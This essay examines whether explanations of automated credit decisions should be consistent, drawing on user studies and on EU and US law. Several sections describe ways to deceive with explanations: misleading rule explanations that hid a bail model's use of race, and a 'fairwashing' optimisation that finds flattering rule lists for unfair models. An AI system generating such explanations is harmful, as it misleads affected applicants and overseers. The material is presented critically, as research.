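The argument from justification depends on whether applicants A and B would mind hearing about only one route to approval. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on this question in the studies they surveyed, because researchers usually assess robustness with mechanical measures. A direct test is still hard to find.

Subhash and colleagues write that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs, and may make bad decisions if that assumption is wrong. This belief is about which inputs a single explanation covers, so A could hold it without caring what the bank told B.

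### Do people expect explanations to cohere?

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and his co-author Simon Myers argue that when people hear an explanation, they expect later statements and choices to fit it. According to a summary of their view by Dix, Turchi and colleagues in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, this unspoken agreement helps people trust each other and work together. For example, if a man says he prefers sausages to poultry, we expect him to choose sausages the next time he has the choice. Myers and Chater think AI explanations should have some of the same consistency.

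The sausage example is about whether someone's choices fit his earlier explanation, which is close to Schauer's idea that giving a reason is a commitment. Dix and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the decisions fit but the reasoning changes, as when someone likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small and a blue Mini because it is blue. A's and B's letters are like the car example, because nothing in A's letter conflicts with refusing B. Dix and colleagues accept that such a change can have a good reason. The expectation also concerns one listener who hears several explanations, whereas A and B hear one each unless they compare letters.

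Dix and colleagues suggest several remedies. The mildest is to admit that an explanation seems to conflict with an earlier one, and preferably to say why. The strictest turns each explanation into a rule that decides later cases nearby. Suppose the bank turned A's letter into the rule "approve people who earn at least 50,000" and applied it to everyone within 10 of her, just far enough to include some people who earn that much. An applicant with an income of 41,000 and savings of 20,000 is 9.5 away. The either-or rule would approve him, but the new rule would refuse him because A happened to apply first, which is a serious drawback of making the letters match this way.

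In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater and Myers recommend questioning AI systems the way we question people. People often make up plausible reasons for their own behaviour without meaning to mislead anyone, and others cope by probing, cross-examining and checking whether the answers fit together. Chater and Myers warn, however, that a coherent AI system may still be deceiving us. If questioners check for consistency, training an explainer to produce it would make the check less informative.

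Neither text tests the claim on people who receive a model's explanations. In a loosely related experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants explained contradictions between a plausible generalisation and particular facts. For one type of problem, 132 of 161 explanations (82 per cent) rejected the generalisation or named an exception to it. Someone who compared A's and B's letters might similarly assume that an unstated difference explained them, rather than conclude that the bank had no reason. That assumption would be right here, but it would also lead people to excuse a bank whose explainer was broken.

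### Consistent procedures and arbitrary models

Psychologists who study procedural justice ask when people find a decision-making process fair. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed that one standard people use is consistency, meaning that a procedure should apply in the same way to different people and at different times. The lender meets this standard because it applied the same thresholds to A and B and used the same method to choose what to tell them. Leventhal's standard concerns how people are treated, so it supports matching letters only if people judge their treatment by their letters. They may well do so, since a refused applicant usually has little other evidence.

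Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked people about a different threat to consistency, which is that equally good models can disagree. They analysed answers from 358 US adults, each of whom considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours or choosing whom to audit for tax. Participants rated the system on four seven-point questions, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first.

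The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.703). Ratings of the model's outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. The two shifts differed significantly, but both are tiny on a scale from −3 to 3.

This seems to count against the idea that people lose faith in a decision when they learn about the alternatives. But before giving their first rating, all participants had read a short lesson on multiplicity that described it as common. The comparison therefore measures the effect of learning that multiplicity affects a particular system, and could miss much of the effect of first learning that multiplicity exists. Participants also didn't find out whether the other model would have changed a decision about them. Meyer and colleagues expect that finding this out would lower the ratings.

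Participants did care about what happens when the models disagree. Given pairs of solutions, they chose a human expert 79.5 per cent of the time it was offered, and a random choice only 27.9 per cent. They generally disliked using the original model, but usually preferred it to chance. Meyer and colleagues find this preference puzzling, because someone who deals with the system once can't predict the result either way. They suggest that people may value the predictability and accountability of a fixed model, which would fit Leventhal's rule.

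The study showed participants no explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about Hancox-Li's complaint that banks don't disclose the alternatives.

### Differences that people accept

People sometimes think it fairer for a system to perform differently across groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants rated imaginary systems that detect cancer in two racial groups. Participants favoured equal accuracy when models trained separately on each group did equally well, or when they had no accuracy figures for those models. When the separate models differed, for example with accuracies of 88 and 78 per cent, participants often thought it fairer for the final system to keep the gap. Their judgements depended on what they thought had caused the gap.

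The researchers recruited through a university engineering and computing department, student housing and data-science groups, so these participants probably knew more about models than most loan applicants. Still, the result suggests that a sentence explaining why the letters differ might satisfy A and B as much as matching letters would.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared five styles of written explanation. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but a favourable outcome affected how fair they found the decision more than the style of explanation did. Tong and colleagues also cite evidence that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. An experiment on consistency should therefore compare refused applicants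 with other refused applicants, because otherwise it may mostly measure disappointment with the outcome.

A study of whether people expect consistent explanations would have to show them two similar cases together. Studies of explanation style don't need to do this. In *Explaining Models* (2019), for example, participants read about a defendant, predicted whether that person would reoffend, and then saw the model's prediction with one of four styles of explanation. They rated how fairly the software had made that prediction before moving on to the next defendant.

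What recipients want from an explanation can conflict with consistency. In the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants often disagreed with fixed assumptions about how much each feature should count. The main study therefore showed participants counterfactuals based on their own weights and asked which they would be more willing to act on to get a loan. If A finds it easy to save and B can easily work more hours, each may prefer a letter that suggests the change they find easier. Personalised advice would then make their letters less alike, for a reason that doesn't appear in the bank's data.

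People may also see contradictions that aren't there. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges thought aloud while using counterfactuals to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The study concluded that even highly educated and experienced decision-makers can struggle to understand what such explanations mean. A could easily read "an income of 50,000 would have got you the loan" as a requirement for everyone, and then think B's letter contradicts hers.

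### Explanations that persuade without being accurate

If people judge a decision by its explanation, a bank can win their approval without improving the decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with law students who knew something about bail. They first asked 47 students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The features students most often ruled out were race and gender, and those they most often wanted included were previous jail time and missed court dates.

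Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two features. They showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of three explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's decisions | Would trust the model |
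|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the main effect is too large to dismiss. If 9.1 per cent is 1 student in 11 and 70 per cent is 7 in 10, chance alone would produce a gap that big less than 1 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

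The misleading explanations could match the model because other features carry information about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani measure the match with

$$\text{fidelity}(E) = 1 - L(E, B)$$

where B is the model, E is the explanation, and L(E, B) can be the share of cases in which they give different outputs. Suppose a lender refuses people because of their race, and everyone of that race lives in one postcode where nobody else lives. An explanation that mentions only the postcode then has a fidelity of 1, although the model never used the postcode. Fidelity in this sense is much weaker than faithfulness.

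Checking the explanations for consistency wouldn't expose the deception either, because each explanation was one set of rules for all defendants, and similar defendants would usually fall under the same rule.

Letting people ask questions may help more. In a follow-up, six participants could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had built the model to be untrustworthy, so distrust was the right response, though Hancox-Li cites the result as a sign that several explanations may not increase trust much. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result favours the kind of questioning that Chater and Myers recommend.

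### Fairwashing and the value of a shared account

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could automate the search for a flattering explanation. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm looks for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but seem fairer, by minimising

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{misc} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

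Here misc is the share of the model's decisions that the list gets wrong, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. β sets how much a fair appearance matters compared with accuracy, and λ sets the penalty for long lists.

The researchers first imagined a group of people who sue the company and receive one explanation for all their decisions. On census data about income, the model's rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. The chosen list had a gap of only 5.8 points and matched 90.8 per cent of the model's decisions. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the list, but the list matched only 74.8 per cent of the model's decisions.

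Answering complaints one at a time was easier, because a list had to give the right decision for only one person and look fair among the people most similar to her. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women in the income data whom the model had rejected and around whom it was measurably unfair. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no measured unfairness for each woman.

A company that must give everyone the same account has less room to invent one, which is a better argument for consistency than anything in the studies of what people expect. Its list would contradict about one decision in eleven in the income data and one in four in the reoffending data, and people could discover this by pooling their letters. The argument has limits, because requiring matching explanations for close neighbours demands much less than requiring one account for everyone. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021),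 in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, also found that fairwashed explanations can work for people outside the original group and carry over to other models, and they expect detection to be difficult.

### Choosing the explanation people will accept

Fairwashing and the manipulated recourse that Slack and colleagues demonstrated both involve deliberate deception, but a bank can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

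Hancox-Li describes a similar moral hazard in choosing among equally good models. An organisation may pick one that gives little weight to race and gender because customers will find its explanation more acceptable. Every letter can then be faithful to the model in use and consistent with the others. A data scientist would know that a combination of other features may stand in for race, but an applicant probably wouldn't.

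The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an advantage, because an expert can add sensible constraints without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li agrees that this helps if the constraints come from knowledge of the world. But when many features are causally entangled, expert knowledge will often fit several very different models, and the organisation still has to choose between them. Hancox-Li therefore wants organisations to account for how they developed the model as well as how it works. This seems right, because nobody could detect the problem from the letters alone.

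A bank that chose its explainer by asking customers which letters seemed fairest would make this hazard worse, because it would be selecting for persuasiveness. The bail experiment shows that an explanation's persuasiveness can have little to do with the model.

### What ratings of fairness can establish

Surveys can test the factual parts of the argument from justification. They could show whether people read an explanation as a defence of the decision, whether they expect a neighbour's letter to match their own, and whether a mismatch makes them more likely to complain. They could also show whether matching letters lead people to drop valid complaints.

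Ratings of fairness can't show that a decision was justified. In the bail experiment, the share of students who trusted the same model ranged from 9 to 88 per cent, depending on what they saw. But Lakkaraju and Bastani also relied on opinion when they counted the model as untrustworthy because students who saw its actual rules rejected it. This suggests that people's judgements are better evidence when they know how the model decides.

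An experiment on A and B could use this difference by having participants see both letters, rate the lender, learn the either-or rule and then rate the lender again. If they objected at first but not after learning the rule, they had needed information about the rule. If they still objected, that would provide some of the evidence that the argument from justification now lacks.

Other participants should see letters from a faulty explainer, to test whether they can tell the difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is a useful model. It gave each participant one AI explanation, which might contain flawed reasoning, and recorded whether the participant noticed an error separately from whether they trusted the system. Without that separation, a study could find that consistent letters increase trust but miss that they also make false explanations harder to spot.

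## What due process and the law require of reasons

The law sets the minimum a bank must tell A and B. Courts and legislatures required officials to give reasons long before machine learning, and they have also dealt with officials who treat similar people differently. These two bodies of law overlap less than one might expect. Many rules entitle people to true reasons for decisions about themselves, and some limit inconsistent decisions by public bodies, but none of the main rules that could apply to A and B requires their explanations to match.

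### What reasons are for

Due process is the principle that people should get a fair procedure before someone takes away something important to them. In the United States it is a constitutional right against the government, so it doesn't bind a private bank, but legislatures have extended parts of it to lenders. Lazar describes due process as being able to see the evidence and reasons for an adverse decision and to mount a defence. People who are given reasons know why they lost and can contest the grounds if they are wrong. Having to state reasons also makes it harder for those in power to act on a whim.

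In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes people. An agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after sending him its reasons and inviting him to reply in writing. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, but the Court ruled against him. It considered how much the benefits mattered to him, how likely the existing procedure was to produce mistakes, how many of those mistakes a hearing would prevent, and what hearings would cost the government.

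Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, weigh explanations in a similar way. In their example, newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

A demand for matching letters does badly on this kind of test. The lender approves anyone with an income of 50,000 or savings of 20,000, and under that rule it correctly refused both A and B, so matching letters wouldn't have prevented any mistake. Showing A what happened to other applicants would be worth the effort only if it could reveal errors she couldn't find from her own letter.

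The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems weaken both notice and hearings, because nobody may be able to tell which rules the computer applied. In Colorado, programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into the software that decided welfare benefits. Citron proposed that such systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision. With that record, a claimant could show that the computer had used an income limit the law didn't contain, without knowing about anyone else's case. Comparing her explanation with other claimants' might not have exposed the error, since a computer that applies the same wrong rule to everyone produces consistent explanations.

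In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right because people need to be able to look after their own interests. She says they have to understand an institution's rules to plan around them and to hold the institution to account when it goes wrong. A's letter serves this purpose only partly, because it leaves out the savings route. Telling A the lender's rule would fix this, whatever B's letter contains.

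#### Where a comparison helps

Giving one person true reasons may not restrain arbitrary power, because those reasons may not reveal that the decision-maker holds other people to a different standard. Suppose a lender requires an income of 50,000 from women and 45,000 from men. The lender could truthfully tell a woman who earns 41,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of 50,000. That gives her correct notice and usable advice, but no sign that the lender discriminates.

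Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if those who hold it apply their rules consistently and treat relevantly similar cases alike. Lazar adds that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals don't have equal standing with those in power. Lazar suggests, as one remedy, a counterfactual that changes only a feature that should be irrelevant, such as race, although models can often infer race from other features.

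Even a perfect version of that test could miss the discrimination against the woman who earns 41,000. Changing only her sex doesn't change the decision, because a man on 41,000 also falls short. The discrimination appears only when we compare the explanations, which give a target of 50,000 for her and 45,000 for him. This is a good argument for comparing explanations even when two people got the same decision, but the comparison works only because they are otherwise identical. A difference between A's and B's letters is much weaker evidence of discrimination, because their finances differ.

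### When people can't check their reasons alone

A person may also need information about others to check whether her own explanation is true. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that a private company's secret software had calculated from their pupils' test results. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. The program calculated the scores together, so correcting the data for one teacher could change the scores of all the others. The federal court concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. It let the due-process claim go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including one for equal protection. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

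The teachers wanted other people's data to check for errors. They weren't complaining that their colleagues had received different explanations.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, describes a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, as published on the case-law site BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed that she had very good credit, although the profiling had led to her being treated as a bad risk. There was therefore good reason to doubt the explanation.

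The Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the customer should get her own data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the intervals within which different data are treated as the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

A could use such a list too. If her letter is true, the lender shouldn't have refused anyone with an income of 50,000 and savings like hers, so she could look for a past applicant who was refused despite having both. Other applicants' finances and the lender's decisions would help her more with this than their letters, although comparing letters can also expose an invented explanation.

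The EU court didn't give customers a general right to other people's data. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal protected data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. So an official may be able to make the comparison even if A can't.

#### Explaining a difference between cases

Doshi-Velez and colleagues come closest to treating consistency as part of an explanation's purpose. They say an explanation should answer at least one of several questions, such as which factors mattered most or whether changing one of them would have changed the decision. Another is why two similar-looking cases came out differently, or two different-looking ones came out the same. They write that a bank may properly treat income as decisive, but we might not want it to rely on income to different degrees in apparently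 similar cases, because that could make its decisions less predictable and trustworthy.

The lender whose decision tree switches from income to savings at a debt of 3,000 does this. The lender that refused A and B holds everyone to the same two thresholds, so it doesn't, though its letters make it look as if it does. An explanation needs to answer only one of the questions, so a true counterfactual is enough on this definition.

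Doshi-Velez and colleagues also note that people usually have to show some reason to suspect a mistake before they can demand an explanation, such as a decision-maker reaching different decisions about two apparently identical people. In American civil cases, the plaintiff typically has to produce evidence of an error before the other side must offer an innocent explanation. A and B could reasonably use their conflicting letters in the same way, to ask the bank what rule it applied, and the bank could answer by stating it. Inconsistency would then be a reason to ask questions rather than a wrong in itself.

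### Inconsistent decisions by public bodies

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, American courts generally defer to a government agency's decision in an individual case, and the agency need only show that the decision wasn't arbitrary or random. But an inconsistency the agency can't explain may make the decision arbitrary. A federal appeals court held in *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996) that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it has a legitimate reason not to. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a labour regulation because the government had reversed a decades-old position on overtime pay with hardly any explanation.

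These cases require officials to explain why they treated people differently or changed their minds, but they don't require the explanations to be alike. Suppose a public agency used the lender's decision tree, and two applicants each had an income of 55,000 and savings of 10,000. The agency would approve the one who owed 2,990 and refuse the one who owed 3,010. It would have to justify the threshold, perhaps by showing that risk rises with debt and that it had to draw the line somewhere. A and B couldn't complain of different treatment, because they got the same decision under the same rule.

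English law is less demanding. In *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered the treatment of companies that had settled a tobacco price-fixing case. The regulator had mistakenly assured one of them that it would benefit if any other company won an appeal. When others won, the regulator kept its word and repaid that company's penalty. Two companies that had settled without such an assurance also asked for their money back.

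The court ruled against the companies, holding that equal treatment isn't a separate principle of English administrative law. Consistency is generally desirable, but a public body breaks the law only if its inconsistency is irrational or breaches some other recognised duty. The regulator had an adequate reason for the difference in treatment. It didn't have to repeat its mistake, though under Peters's version of equality it would have had some reason to do so.

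The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on inconsistency between courts. In *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), the parents of a soldier killed in a military plane crash had failed to get a pension that families of other victims of the crash had won in a different branch of the court system. The European court found, by ten votes to seven, that this didn't violate the right to a fair trial. It considers whether there are deep and long-lasting conflicts in the case law, and whether the country has a way to resolve them and uses it. In *Beian v. Romania* (2007), it found a violation because Romania's highest court had itself been giving contradictory rulings.

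If human rights law can tolerate opposite outcomes for two families after one crash, it is hard to see how it could forbid two true explanations of the same outcome. The stronger argument for A and B is certainty, because people need to be able to work out what the rules are and contradictory rulings make that difficult. Letters that each mention a different route also make it slightly harder, but the bank can fix that by publishing the rule.

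### Rights to an explanation in European law

Three EU laws could give a refused borrower a right to an explanation.

| Law | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and a way to contest them | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | An explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing | The directive told member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026 |
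| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision | Disputable, for the reasons below |

#### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this "a version of algorithmic due process". Many scholars doubt how much Article 22 helps, because it leaves out many kinds of automated decision.

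The Court of Justice narrowed that gap for credit in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to the lender.

Courts disagreed about how specific the information about a decision must be. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weights that a system gave to different factors across all cases. An Austrian court took a similar view. Such an explanation is consistent because it is the same for everyone, but it can mislead. A model might give income half the weight overall and still refuse a particular person because of her credit history.

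*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* goes further and requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to asking for a counterfactual. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it.

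A's letter is accurate but probably falls short of this standard. It explains how a higher income would have changed the result, but not that the lender also considered her savings, or that either amount would have been enough. B's letter explains the role of savings but omits income. If the lender added the missing information, both letters would give the same rule. The GDPR would then have made the explanations consistent without requiring anyone to compare them, because each applicant is entitled to know how the lender used her own data.

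This works because the lender's rule fits in one sentence. If a model uses hundreds of features, the lender has to choose which to include in a readable account, and two different choices could both satisfy the court's test. The press release doesn't mention any duty to make the same choice for similar people.

#### The Consumer Credit Directive

The directive is easier to trigger than Article 22 of the GDPR. Górski points out that automated processing need only be involved in assessing a person's creditworthiness, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve the result. Article 18(8) entitles the borrower to a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the bank to review its assessment.

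Article 18 also limits what may count as a reason, by requiring the assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A bank that refused someone because of her friends on social media would probably break this rule, even if its explanation was honest and everyone like her got the same one. The rule therefore gives A a standard for testing the bank's reasons, which a matching letter would not.

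#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

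It isn't clear whether the right to an explanation has taken effect. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't postpone Article 86 by name. But it postpones until 2 December 2027 the sections that classify these systems as high-risk and regulate them. One can argue that the right began in August 2026, or that it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. The amendments also largely exempt high-risk systems already in use before the later date, unless someone significantly changes their design from that date on. A private lender that keeps its old model might therefore not have to comply for years.

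Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring at all, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. This goes a little too far, because the article is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. It could still fill gaps, such as loans the directive doesn't cover. For ordinary consumer credit, though, Górski is probably right that the directive matters more.

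Both laws require that a person receive a clear and meaningful explanation. Neither contains anything like the consistency condition that Jiang and colleagues define, so her neighbour's letter matters only if it helps to show that she didn't receive such an explanation.

### Should the law ask for justifications instead?

Górski thinks that lawyers have settled for the wrong kind of explanation. Developers invented explainers to debug and improve their models, and the output often means little to a customer. In studies by Górski and others, even lawyers struggled with explainers that highlighted the influential words in a text, because they were used to facts and chains of argument. A bank can formally comply with the law by sending a customer a list of weights that leaves her no better able to respond.

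The proposed alternative relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to the result, not to describe which neurons fired or what passing thoughts she had during the hearing. Górski wants banks to do the same, and argues that the right to an explanation should already be read this broadly.

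This would probably make explanations more consistent. A justification appeals to general rules, so A and B would both learn that the lender requires enough income or enough savings and that they had neither. This would also support the argument from justification, because people would be right to read the letter as a justification.

A bank could write a convincing justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. A judge who gives reasons is committed to them, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if they don't hold up. The judge also made the decision. If a model decides and someone else writes the reasons afterwards, those reasons may have had no influence on the decision.

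Górski's own examples show why the technical account still matters. In one, a customer learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan if she had been 50 or younger, which Górski notes she could use in court as evidence of age discrimination. A bank that had to give only a legal justification probably wouldn't mention this. In another, the American case of *Loomis*, the courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score partly because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. The defendant got a justification but couldn't find out how the software had scored him.

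Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. The results could be consistent without being true, as with a language model trained on matching refusal letters. Górski acknowledges that language models can present false information as fact. To guard against this, the rules would have to reflect what the credit model does, not just the bank's policy.

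A justification that ignored the procedure and principles *actually applied* would also fall short legally, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of them. Lazar's objection to bare justifications applies here too. Górski's proposal is best understood as an addition to the required account. The bank should report truthfully what the model did, and then defend it in terms that a customer can dispute. If it can't defend what the model did, it should change the decision.

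### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

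These notices list reasons instead of changes that would have reversed the decision. The lender's rule uses only income and savings, and A and B fell short on both, so each notice could list the same two reasons, without the jump in their counterfactuals. But the lender wouldn't have to tell either of them that meeting just one of the two requirements would have been enough, and in that respect the notices would be less useful than the letters.

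With more features, the lender has to choose which reasons to list. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The choice can change the main reason:

| | Income points | Savings points |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 18 |
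| Average of all applicants | 32 | 16 |

Suppose a rejected applicant lost 5 points on income and 8 on savings compared with the average for those who just passed, but 12 on income and 6 on savings compared with the average for all applicants. Her main reason would be savings under the first comparison and income under the second, so two lenders with the same scoring model could lawfully give her different main reasons. A lender that uses the same method for everyone will usually give similar applicants similar lists of reasons, because it compares them all with the same averages. This consistency is useful, but the regulation doesn't require lenders to check for it.

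#### Is inconsistent reasoning disparate treatment?

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard make a stronger claim about American law. They write that a lender breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it judges men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history, even if it approves both groups equally often. They call this disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. They cite the statute but no court decision that applied it this way.

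They are probably right about a lender that really has separate standards for men and women. The act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider sex or race when evaluating creditworthiness. Equal approval rates are no defence. But the regulation defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others, so someone approved on the same terms as everyone else might struggle to show that she had lost anything.

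It is much harder to get from different explanations to different standards. Disparate treatment depends on why the lender treated two people differently, and two feature attributions can differ because the people do. A theorem that Popoola and Sheppard prove in support of their method makes this clear. If a model responds to feature k in the same way for an applicant x and her match x̃ from the other group, then

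$$\text{attribution}_k(x) - \text{attribution}_k(\tilde{x}) \approx (x_k - \tilde{x}_k) \times s_k$$

where s_k is how steeply the model's output rises with that feature. Popoola and Sheppard take the theorem to show that their choice of baseline isolates discrimination. But the proof assumes the same slope for both people, so it describes a model that treats them alike. The attributions still differ whenever the two people's features do, and the inconsistency score doesn't subtract this difference.

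To compute the score, the lender must also know each applicant's group. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking about race or sex, so many would have to guess applicants' groups before forming the pairs.

A high inconsistency score is therefore a reason to investigate, but a court would need better evidence before it found disparate treatment. For the lender that requires an income of 50,000 from women and 45,000 from men, an investigator could gather such evidence by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and comparing the target incomes in the two explanations. A gap of 5,000 would be hard to explain by anything except sex.
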